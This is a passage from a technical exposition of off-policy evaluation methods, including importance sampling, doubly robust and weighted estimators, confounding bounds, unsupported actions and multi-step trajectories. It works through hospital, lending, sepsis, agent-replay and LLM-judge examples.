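They agreed because they were the same calculation. Each propensity was the share $n_{x,a}/n_x$ of loans in context $x$ that got action $a$. If those loans earned an average reward of $\bar r(x,a)$, then

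$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x\sum_a n_{x,a}\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid x)}{n_{x,a}/n_x}\,\bar r(x,a) = \sum_x \frac{n_x}{n}\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)\,\bar r(x,a).$$

The right-hand side is the direct method with the recorded averages as its reward model. The weights average exactly 1, so self-normalizing changes nothing. The cancellation that turned DM+-IS into plain IS also turns DR into plain IS. Cross-fitting and a few empty cells account for the small differences. If the hospital's analyst gets 0.80 from all of these methods using one table of counts, the results together are still only one piece of evidence.

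Estimators that don't reduce to the same formula can still share an error. The researchers also fitted gradient-boosted models to 15 recorded features of each loan and borrower. With the switch on, the resulting estimates of the visit policy were all too low, by 43 to 55 dollars on average, yet they agreed more closely than with the switch off. The gap between the highest and lowest estimate in a run averaged about 18 dollars with the switch on and 26 with it off.

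### Leaving some decisions to chance

Hidden traits can't influence a decision made at random. In most of JUBILEE's runs, the lender chose 8% of its contacts and discounts at random and marked them in the records. An analyst can evaluate a policy from these decisions alone, because their propensities are known exactly. With the switch on, the average error for the visit policy was −5 dollars in one version of the simulator and −9 in the other, both within one standard error of zero. The intervals contained the true value in 36 of 40 runs.

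These intervals were about three times as wide as DR's. The lender randomized about 59,000 decisions per run but spread them over 44 combinations of contact and discount, so only about 1,350 matched any one policy. For the visit policy with the switch on, random decisions gave a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 62 and 51 dollars in the two versions, compared with 60 and 59 for DR. For the text-message policy, where DR had little bias, random decisions did much worse, with an RMSE of about 80 dollars compared with 18. More data would favor random decisions for the visit policy, because it would reduce the noise that makes up nearly all of their error but not the bias that makes up nearly all of DR's.

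Randomizing can make outcomes worse. It lowered the value of the lender's existing policy by about 0.5%, and in a hospital it would harm patients. Suppose a coin flip decides the dose for 80 of the 1,000 patients. If doctors had been giving the bold dose to the severely ill, about 10 of the 80 would be harmed, compared with 6 under usual care. If they had been giving it to the sturdy patients instead, about 20 would be harmed. The standard error of an estimate from these 80 patients would be 0.04 to 0.05, which is usually small enough to tell a value of 0.86 from 0.71 but not to show that 0.86 is above the threshold. It is less than twice DR's 0.028 because, with only two doses, half of the randomized patients get each one.

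Some software makes random choices even when nobody has planned an experiment. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose using the randomness in how a recommendation system or chatbot picks what to show. The system would also record one item it could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was relative to the one it showed. Hidden factors may have affected which two items were candidates, but the system chose between them at random, with known odds. The method estimates the effect of a feature of the content, such as a friendly tone, rather than the value of a whole policy. Doctors don't choose doses with known odds, so old charts can't provide this information.

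### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

If nobody can randomize, the analyst can still ask how much a hidden factor could change the answer. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a model that limits how far the hidden factor can move the odds of an action from the odds the chart implies:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\pi_b(a \mid x,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a \mid x,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a \mid x)\big)} \le \Gamma.$$

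At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. At $\Gamma = 2$, something missing from the chart could double or halve the odds of the bold dose. For a given $\Gamma$, the analyst finds the lowest and highest possible values of each action, then averages the lows and highs separately, weighting each action by its probability under the target policy.

For the bold dose at $\Gamma = 1.5$, the recorded safe rate of 0.70 is right for the 10% of patients who got it. For the other 90%, the worst case multiplies the recorded harm rate of 0.30 by 1.5, which leaves a safe rate of 0.55. The lowest possible rate for everyone is then $0.1 \times 0.70 + 0.9 \times 0.55 = 0.565$. The same calculation for both doses gives these ranges, ignoring sampling noise:

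| $\Gamma$ | New policy, 60% bold doses | Milder policy, 20% bold doses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.84 to 0.93 |

The new policy could be safe enough if $\Gamma$ is above 1.44, so the case for rejecting it is fairly weak. The milder policy stays above 0.85 until $\Gamma$ reaches 1.86. Namkoong and colleagues call such a threshold the design sensitivity.

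The ranges are wide because they are calculated for a hidden factor whose relationship to outcomes shifts the estimate as far up or down as the limit allows. The severe illness in the example changes the odds of the bold dose by a factor of up to 3.9 but moves the policy's value only from 0.80 to 0.86. A worst-case factor could cause the same shift at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.6.

The method also affects how tight the bounds are. Namkoong and colleagues tested theirs on simulated sepsis patients, where a hidden factor affected only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. They define $\Gamma$ by comparing two patients with the same chart, so their values aren't on the same scale as those above. With data generated at $\Gamma = 5$, their bounds showed that giving antibiotics at once was better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides each weighted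 outcome by $\Gamma$, showed this only up to 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, the limits were 2.78 and 1.32.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. But any range is narrow if the analyst picks a small enough $\Gamma$, and the records can't show which value is right. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions. A recorded factor can also serve as a rough guide. In the earlier example, kidney disease changed the odds of the bold dose by a factor of up to 5.4. If doctors could be acting on an unrecorded factor nearly that important, the range would be too wide to support a decision.

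Guarding against hidden factors can also lead to a worse policy when those factors are weak. Hess and colleagues used their bounds to choose policies in a simulation, and measured how far each policy improved on choosing treatments at random. When the true $\Gamma$ was 2, ordinary DR led to a slightly larger improvement than the bounds did, 1.30 compared with 1.12. When it was 6, the improvement from DR fell to 0.18, while the improvement from the bounds was still 0.89. The researchers had set $\Gamma$ to its true value in both cases.

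Hidden factors can bias estimates much more when decisions are repeated. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, a hidden coin flip determines the reward and also tilts every decision toward one action, though the actions have no effect. Always taking that action is worth 0.50. With $\Gamma = 2$ on their scale, the expected estimate is 0.59 after one decision and 0.97 after ten. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) derives bounds for hidden factors that change independently at each step, and finds that existing methods give extremely wide bounds when the factors persist. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) derives the tightest possible bounds for processes with no fixed end, but computing them is a hard optimization problem.

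### Actions nobody has tried

Now suppose there is no hidden factor, but doctors have never given the bold dose. Let $\mathcal U(x)$ be the set of actions that the logging policy never takes in context $x$. With correct propensities, DR's correction replaces the reward model's average prediction with the true mean for every other action. It never sees an outcome for the actions in $\mathcal U(x)$, so the predictions for those stay as they are:

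$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a \in \mathcal U(x)} \pi_e(a \mid x)\,\big(\hat q(x,a) - q(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

Plain IS is DR with $\hat q = 0$. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) derive both results in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. If the reward model extrapolates from smaller doses and predicts a safe rate of 0.90 for the bold dose, the expected DR estimate is $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.90 = 0.92$, but the true value is 0.80. With 1,000 records, the usual standard error would be only 0.003, because it treats the prediction of 0.90 as exact. Douglas and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the logging policy takes only actions that the target policy never would. IS then always returns zero, so its variance is also zero.

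How the analyst scores the outcomes now matters even more. If 1 means safe, the expected IS estimate is the 0.38 from earlier. If 1 means harmful, using IS assumes in effect that the untried dose never causes harm, and the expected harm rate is 0.02, which implies a safe rate of 0.98. This assumption is dangerous, since doctors may have avoided the dose because it is risky. Self-normalized IS gives 0.95, which is the value of always giving the cautious dose.

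An analyst who knows the propensities can detect the gap from the average weight. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight and the share of the new policy's actions that the old policy never takes add up to 1. Here the average weight is 0.4, so the records contain no information on 60% of the new policy's actions.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, estimate the supported part as usual and put bounds on the rest. If the analyst knows only that a safe rate lies between 0 and 1, the new policy's value lies between 0.38 and 0.98. To narrow such a range, they assume a limit on how quickly an action's mean reward can change between similar contexts. For example, suppose doctors give the bold dose only to patients whose kidney function is at least 30 on some scale, and the dose is safe for 60% of patients at 30. If the safe rate changes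 by at most one percentage point per unit, the dose is safe for between 50% and 70% of patients at 20. The records can't confirm that limit below 30, but the analyst can try several limits and report how the range changes. The limit would not help if no patient had ever received the dose.

The analyst can also decline to evaluate policies that rely too much on untried actions. Sachdeva and colleagues compared this approach with several alternatives in programs that search for a good policy, using image-classification and credit-card data. Limiting the search to policies that rarely take untried actions worked well, and so did DR. But when the researchers removed input features from the reward model, DR's results got much worse. The limited search was unaffected because it uses no reward model. The researchers recommend limiting the search, especially when the reward model may be wrong.

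With 0/1 rewards, if a policy takes unsupported actions no more than 5% of the time, those actions can bias the estimate of its value by at most 0.05. The hospital could therefore evaluate a version of its policy that gives the bold dose only to the kinds of patients who have already received it, if there are any. An estimate for everyone else would require expert annotations or giving the dose to a few of them.

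## Sequences of decisions

A patient with low potassium often needs several doses, and each dose affects the condition the doctor sees before choosing the next. A Markov decision process is the usual model for such linked decisions. At step $t$ the patient is in a state $s_t$, the doctor takes an action $a_t$, and a reward $r_t$ follows. The patient then moves to a state $s_{t+1}$, with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. Each record is now a trajectory of $H$ steps, and the policy value is the average total reward. Many papers also discount later rewards, but the formulas below do not.

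Suppose every patient in the worked example gets $H$ doses. Both policies choose each dose with the same probabilities as before, and each dose is safe as often as before. The only reward comes at the end and is 1 if no dose caused harm and 0 otherwise. The state records which dose is next and whether the patient has already come to harm. The new policy's value is $0.80^H$, which is 0.328 for five doses and 0.107 for ten.

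### Weights that multiply

The importance weight of a trajectory is the product of its one-step weights, $\rho_{1:H} = \rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_H$. A patient who got five bold doses has a weight of $6^5 = 7{,}776$, and one who got five cautious doses has a weight of 0.017.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* how the noise grows with the number of steps, $H$. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight of a trajectory is the one-step average raised to the power $H$. In the example, the one-step average is $0.9 \times 0.444^2 + 0.1 \times 6^2 = 3.78$, so the effective sample size is roughly the number of patients divided by $3.78^H$.

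| Doses per patient | Average squared weight | Effective sample size, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.78 | 265 |
| 5 | 769 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 592,000 | 0.0017 |

Kish's formula can't give an effective sample size below 1, so an analyst who computes it from actual weights will never see the last figure. A result near 1 may therefore mean that the records are far worse than they look. With ten doses, the new policy would give six or more bold doses to 63% of patients. The old policy does this for about one patient in 6,800, so only about one in seven sets of 1,000 records contains any such patient.

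When rewards arrive along the way, the analyst can improve the estimator slightly by multiplying each reward $r_t$ by $\rho_{1:t}$ alone. The later weights can be left out because later actions can't change an earlier reward. This step-wise importance sampling (IS) is still unbiased, but it doesn't help in the example, where the only reward comes last.

### The recursive estimator

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that step-wise IS works backward through a trajectory, one step at a time. Let $G_t$ be the estimate of the total reward from step $t$ onward, with $G_{H+1} = 0$. Then

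$$G_t = \rho_t\,(r_t + G_{t+1}).$$

This is ordinary one-step IS, with $s_t$ as the context and $r_t + G_{t+1}$ as the reward. The mean of that reward is $Q(s_t,a_t)$, the expected total reward after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and following the target policy from then on. An analyst with a fitted model $\hat Q$ can therefore apply the one-step doubly robust (DR) formula at every step:

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\,\big(r_t + D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big), \qquad \hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a).$$

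The recursion starts from $D_{H+1} = 0$, and the final estimate is the average of $D_1$ over patients.

Suppose a patient got a cautious dose and then a bold one, both safe, and $\hat Q$ is correct. The model's prediction is 0.80 before the second dose and 0.70 after the doctor picks the bold dose, so $D_2 = 0.80 + 6 \times (1 - 0.70) = 2.60$. Its prediction is 0.64 before the first dose and 0.76 after the cautious choice, so $D_1 = 0.64 + 0.444 \times (2.60 - 0.76) = 1.46$. If the second dose had caused harm, $D_2$ would have been $-3.40$ and $D_1$ would have been $-1.21$. Single values can fall far outside the possible range, but the second step is right on average, because $0.7 \times 2.60 + 0.3 \times (-3.40) = 0.80$.

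The proof that the estimator is unbiased follows the same backward order. Suppose $D_{t+1}$ is right on average, so that its mean in each state is the true value $V(s_{t+1})$. The mean of $r_t + D_{t+1}$ after action $a_t$ is then $Q(s_t,a_t)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[D_t \mid s_t] = \hat V(s_t) + \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s_t)\big(Q(s_t,a) - \hat Q(s_t,a)\big) = V(s_t).$$

Since $D_{H+1}$ is exactly correct, the mean of every earlier $D_t$ is also correct. As in the one-step case, the propensities must be exact and $\hat Q$ must be fitted on other trajectories, but $\hat Q$ need not be correct.

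Jiang and Li also derive the variance recursively. Let $\mathbb{E}_t$ and $\operatorname{Var}_t$ treat all states and actions before step $t$ as known, and let $\Delta = \hat Q - Q$ be the model's error. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}_t[D_t] = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_t[V(s_t)]}_{\text{states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\operatorname{Var}_t(\rho_t\Delta \mid s_t)\big]}_{\text{actions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\operatorname{Var}_{t+1}[r_t]\big]}_{\text{rewards}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\operatorname{Var}_{t+1}[D_{t+1}]\big]}_{\text{later steps}}.$$

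The first three parts correspond to those of the one-step estimator. The last part multiplies all the noise from later steps by $\rho_t^2$, and this repeats at each step. A perfect model removes the action part at every step, but the randomness in how patients respond remains, multiplied by the squared product of the earlier weights.

Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can avoid this if the analyst assumes nothing about which histories are alike. When the only reward comes at the end, the variance per trajectory is at least

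$$\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}\Big[\rho_{1:t-1}^2\,\operatorname{Var}_t\big[V(s_t)\big]\Big],$$

where the empty product $\rho_{1:0}$ is 1. DR with a perfect $\hat Q$ has exactly this variance. In the example it gives these standard errors with 1,000 patients:

| Doses per patient | True value | Plain IS | DR, correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.375 | 0.229 |
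| 10 | 0.107 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

With ten doses, both estimators are useless. Plain IS would usually come out well below 0.107 and very occasionally come out enormous.

The results are better when the two policies are closer or there are more data. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, Jiang and Li used 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps. DR beat both IS and its self-normalized version for all four target policies, and usually did so even with a constant guess for $\hat Q$. Jiang and Li also used the estimates to decide whether to replace the old policy, switching only if the lower end of a candidate's confidence interval was above the old policy's value. DR led to much larger improvements than IS, which rarely justified switching to a very different policy. When the candidates were deliberately made worse than the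 old policy, DR and IS were about equally safe with 5,000 trajectories.

### Trading some bias for less noise

Unfolding the recursion gives a formula that makes it easy to swap in other weights:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat V(s_{i,1}) + \sum_i\sum_t w_{i,t}\,\big[r_{i,t} + \hat V(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big].$$

Each bracket compares the model's prediction at one step with what happened next. In ordinary DR, $w_{i,t}$ is patient $i$'s $\rho_{1:t}$ divided by $n$. In the weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimator of Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the divisor is the sum of $\rho_{1:t}$ over all patients. *More Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation through Regularized Targeted Learning* (2019) gives WDR in essentially the compact form above.

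WDR is biased in finite samples. Thomas and Brunskill argue that the bias is acceptable because strict guarantees based on unbiased estimates often need an impractical amount of data, and users mostly want a small error. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value under the support condition if either the weights are bounded or all the records come from one policy and the horizon is finite.

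They describe the bias as a pull toward the old policy's value. If there is only one record, its normalized weight is 1 at every step. If the model also always predicts zero, the estimate is that patient's outcome under the old policy. In the hospital, this bias would make the new policy look safer than it is. A correct model removes the bias.

Their other estimator, MAGIC (model and guided importance sampling combining), also uses the model to avoid the largest products. It computes several estimates, each of which applies the weighted correction up to a different step and relies on the model after that. It then averages them, with weights chosen to minimize the estimated mean squared error. In Thomas and Brunskill's simulations, its error was often orders of magnitude below that of earlier methods. But the weights depend on an estimate of each candidate's bias, and short records contain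 little evidence about the model's errors late in a trajectory.

### Counting visits instead of multiplying weights

In the example, all unharmed patients waiting for a fifth dose have the same prospects, however many bold doses they have had, but the product of weights still depends on that number. The new policy would bring 41% of patients to that state and the old policy brings 73%, so each patient in it should be weighted by $0.41 / 0.73 = 0.56$. If the fifth dose is bold, the weight becomes $0.56 \times 6 = 3.4$, whereas the product of weights could be as high as 7,776.

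This is a state-visit ratio, the probability that the target policy reaches a state and takes an action there, divided by the same probability for the logging policy:

$$\omega_t(s,a) = \frac{\Pr_{\pi_e}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)}{\Pr_{\pi_b}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)}.$$

Jiang and Li show that when different histories can lead to the same state, this ratio replaces $\rho_{1:t-1}$ in the lower bound. In the example with 1,000 patients, the lowest possible standard error falls from 0.229 to 0.027 for five doses and from 2.7 to 0.014 for ten.

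Kallus and Uehara combined these ratios with a fitted $\hat Q$ in 2019, in effect using $w_{i,t} = \omega_t/n$ in the formula above. As in the one-step case, the bias depends on the product of the errors, which are now the error in the ratio and the error in $\hat Q$.

Unlike the product of weights, the method requires the state to contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. If potassium builds up over several bold doses, patients who have had four of them are not interchangeable with patients who have had none. Adding the dose history to the state would fix this, but if the state contains the full history, only one path leads to each state and the ratio equals the product of weights again.

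The ratio also has to be estimated with a fitted model, even when the propensities are known, because it depends on how patients respond. Many methods for fitting it need a second family of functions rich enough to detect errors in the fitted ratio. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) replaces this requirement with the simpler one that the chosen type of model can approximate the true ratio.

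*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that support is still necessary, but now for every combination of state and action that the target policy can reach. Van der Laan and Kallus offer a fallback that counts only rewards earned before the target policy first reaches an unsupported combination. If rewards are nonnegative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value, which is a cautious estimate of safety only if a reward of 1 means safe.

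### What the 2021 benchmark found

Experiments comparing these methods often disagreed, partly because each used its own test problems. Voloshin, Le and colleagues, in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tested 33 methods on eight simulated environments, from small graphs to video games. They varied the horizon, the randomness, the difference between the policies and the quality of the models, and computed each true value from 10,000 runs of the target policy.

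No method was consistently best. The table shows how often the five most successful methods came within 10% of the best result. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) is a direct method that learns $\hat Q$ by repeated regression, each time predicting the immediate reward plus the current estimate of the rewards that follow.

| Method | Share of conditions near the best |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | 30.0% |
| FQE alone | 23.7% |
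| A state-visit ratio method | 19.0% |
| WDR with FQE | 17.8% |
| MAGIC with a multi-step version of FQE | 17.3% |

Methods that combined a model with weights could do worse than the model alone when the policies differed greatly, the environment was random or the propensities were estimated. They consistently improved on the model alone when data were plentiful or the model was badly misspecified. WDR often beat plain DR. Direct methods that learned the environment's state transitions were among the weakest direct methods, because small errors in each prediction accumulate.

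Differences between the policies sometimes increased error more than a long horizon did. Starting from a short horizon and similar policies, Voloshin and colleagues lengthened the horizon in one test and made the policies more different in another, so that the largest possible product of weights was the same in both. The longer horizon increased the error about tenfold, and the larger difference between policies increased it about a hundredfold. The horizon and the difference between policies could also both be extreme, as in Enduro, a racing game with 1,000 steps, where no direct method was clearly more accurate than the plain average of the old policy's rewards.

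The benchmark had no task with both complex inputs and a moderate number of steps, and Voloshin and colleagues suggested dialogue as a candidate. More recent studies of language models are closer to that case.

### Sepsis: 500 patients, an effective sample of two

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses intensive-care records to evaluate a policy that chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments, and a separate model picks one based on predicted survival. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, slightly discounted.

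On 500 test patients, who averaged between nine and ten decisions each, a WDR-type estimator estimated the policy's value at 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.091 to 0.300. But the effective sample size at the end of the trajectories was 1.9, and one patient had about two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers had limited each one-step weight to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the one-step weights.

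FQE alone gave 0.685, so the weighted correction added almost 0.2. Pei and colleagues are somewhat reassured that both estimates favor the new policy over the clinicians. But both use the same fitted $\hat Q$, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. For a policy that picks treatments at random, FQE gave 0.395 and the weighted estimator gave −1.498, although the true value can't be below −1. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from fitting the models.

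Even a small neural network trained only to copy the clinicians' choices had an effective sample size of 2.46. Its one-step weights were rarely extreme, but small differences from the fitted model of the clinicians' behavior multiplied over the stay.

At a hospital in Beijing, Pei and colleagues mixed each policy with the clinicians' own choices until the effective sample size was at least about 10% of the validation patients. The estimated advantage was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the patients and the set of treatments also differed, but they suggest that making a policy easy to evaluate can mean moving it much closer to current practice.

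### Replaying an agent's old runs

Language-model agents work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results, and can take dozens of steps. To save money, companies may switch between a cheap model and a stronger one partway through a run. A common shortcut for testing such a switch is to reuse logged outputs and assume the rest of the run would have gone the same way.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this assumption in August 2026 with agents that fix software bugs, using a small and a larger model from the Qwen family and about 900 runs. Gonuguntla stopped runs 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the files as they were at that point, and let the other model continue. In control runs, the original model continued instead, to show how much runs vary without a switch.

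| Switch | Different first action after the switch | Same, original model continues | Logged steps still valid after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large, early | 74% | 35% | 3% |
| Large to small, early | 77% | 6% | 8% |

After late switches, 34% to 39% of the logged steps remained valid. Gonuguntla then predicted the result of each switch from the new model's own logged run on the same task. The predictions matched the outcome in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. Gonuguntla predicted failure for all three runs that succeeded and success for two that failed. Always predicting failure would have produced two fewer errors.

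Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. The invalid steps are stronger evidence because they don't depend on whether the agent succeeds.

Replay uses no weights, so this is not a test of DR. Gonuguntla expects weighting to struggle too, because runs last up to 50 steps and the old model gives almost no probability to most texts the new one would write. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model's probabilities before and after further training. The original model gave the trained model's individual actions about as much probability as its own. But over a whole successful run by the trained model, the logarithm of the probability ratio reached about 228. If that is a natural logarithm, the run's importance weight would be about $10^{99}$. These weights are for whole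 runs. The next section covers the token-by-token weights within a single reply.

### Simulating the environment

If the weights are unusable, the analyst can fall back on the direct method and run the new agent in a learned simulation. In June 2026, Liu, Xiong and colleagues proposed such a system in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They train a world model on the old agent's runs to predict what the environment will return, such as the next page of a shopping site. The new agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation in a compressed numerical form, and the agent responds to it. Another part of the model predicts the rewards, and averaging them over many simulated runs gives the estimate.

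The world model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines the whole observation at once. When a model instead writes an observation one word at a time, an early mistake can distort the rest. Liu and colleagues avoid this within a step, but acknowledge that errors can still carry over from one step to the next.

They tested it on text-based question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. For each agent, they made five versions by replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. They then checked whether the estimates ranked the versions correctly, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the order is perfect and −1 when it is reversed.

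| Method | Mean rank correlation | Lowest of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalized IS | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| FQE | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method from the benchmark | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| DR | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Plain IS | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The older methods followed the 2021 benchmark's protocol and had the old agent's exact probabilities where they needed them. FQE, one of the safest choices in 2021, was barely better than chance here. Even the 0.48 for self-normalized IS is partly an accident, because the computer rounded some tiny weights to zero, which produced ties.

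Five of the six tests ranked only five versions of one agent, which differed mainly in how randomly they acted. For the agent with the lowest correlation, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. A good ranking doesn't mean the values are right, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that theirs are.

The simulation has the same bias as the direct method, with no real outcomes to correct it. The world model was trained on states the old agent visited, so it has to extrapolate when the new agent reaches different ones. Its errors can also compound. In the hospital example, the model that ignores the dose overestimates the safe rate by 0.125 after one dose. After ten doses, it predicts that 46% of patients will remain safe, but the true figure is 11%.

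Liu and colleagues' method may also be biased because it steers the simulation toward observations that make the new agent's later actions more likely. This improved the rankings, but a real shopping site doesn't choose its next page according to what the customer is likely to do afterward. If the steering leads the agent into situations it handles well, the estimate will be too high. DR's weighted comparison with recorded outcomes is the natural remedy, but over a long run it needs the same products of weights that simulation was meant to avoid.

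## Language models: when the action is a text

Unlike the hospital, a company evaluating a new chatbot can try the new policy on old contexts without harming anyone, because no user has to see the replies. The context is the conversation so far, the action is the whole reply, and the reward is a rating of that reply. The new model can answer as many old prompts as the company will pay for, but somebody still has to rate the answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a setting in which text is cheap but trustworthy ratings, from experts or from the effect on users, are expensive.

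### A judge as the reward model

Most developers give the rating to a judge, a language model that scores replies. The judge is then the reward model $\hat q(x,a)$. Nobody can average its predictions over every possible text, so the company draws one reply $\tilde a_j$ from the new model for each prompt $x_j$ and averages the scores:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat q(x_j,\tilde a_j).$$

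Judges often favor longer replies regardless of quality. If a company has only such a judge's scores, collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*).

Suppose the old model writes a short reply 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, while the new model writes long replies 60% of the time. People accept 95% of short replies and 70% of long ones. These numbers are the same as in the hospital example, so the new model's value is again 0.80, and the company also wants at least 0.85. The judge estimates the acceptance rate correctly for short replies but overestimates it as 85% for long ones. The direct estimate is therefore $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.85 = 0.89$.

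The company also has human ratings $r_i$ of $n$ replies that the old model wrote. A doubly robust (DR) estimator can use them to correct the judge:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat q(x_j,\tilde a_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

The action is an exact text, so its weight is the ratio of the two models' probabilities of writing that text. If only length mattered, long replies would get a weight of 6, the correction would be $0.1 \times 6 \times (-0.15) = -0.09$, and the estimate would be 0.80.

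### The weight of a whole reply

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reply's importance weight is therefore a product, as it was for a series of doses. For a reply with $T$ tokens, *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, writes it as

$$\rho = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}{\pi_b(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}.$$

Here $a_t$ is one token and $a_{<t}$ is the text before it.

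Suppose two slightly different models choose between the same two words at every token. The old model picks each word half the time, and the new model picks the first one 60% of the time. The ratio of the new probability to the old is then 1.2 or 0.8 for each token, and the average squared ratio is $0.5 \times 1.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.8^2 = 1.04$. Over $T$ independent tokens, the average squared weight is $1.04^T$. A typical old reply has equal numbers of the two words, so its weight is $0.96^{T/2}$.

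| Tokens in the reply | Weight of a typical reply | Average squared weight | Effective sample size, 5,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 50 | 99 |
| 200 | 0.017 | 2,550 | 2 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 129,000 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 330 million | 0.00002 |

At 500 tokens, almost every old reply has a weight near zero, and the weights average 1 only because a few extremely rare replies have enormous ones. In nearly any real set of ratings, the DR correction would be close to zero and the estimate would stay near the judge's 0.89. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves more generally that when the average weight in the sample is almost always close to zero, DR keeps nearly all of the judge's bias, and the rare large weights still inflate its variance.

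Training algorithms need such weights too, but usually approximate them. According to *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), the standard approach is to apply the ratios token by token and add up the results. That makes training more stable, but the sum does not estimate a policy's value. Each ratio averages 1, so if every reply had 300 tokens and earned a reward of 1, the estimate would average 300 instead of 1. The training method GSPO uses the geometric mean of the ratios instead. *VESPO* criticizes this because it can give replies of different lengths the same weight when their true weights differ. In the example above, a typical reply would get a weight of 0.98 at any length.

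### Prediction-powered inference

The simplest way to avoid unstable weights is to leave them out. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge by its plain average error on the rated replies:

$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat q(x_j,\tilde a_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

This is the DR formula with every weight equal to one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that PPI is unbiased for samples of any size when the rated and unrated replies come from the same distribution. Here they come from two different models. The first sum averages $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}[\hat q]$, and the second averages $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[q-\hat q]$. Subtracting the true value, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}[q]$, gives

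$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{PPI}}] - V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}[\hat q-q] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\hat q-q].$$

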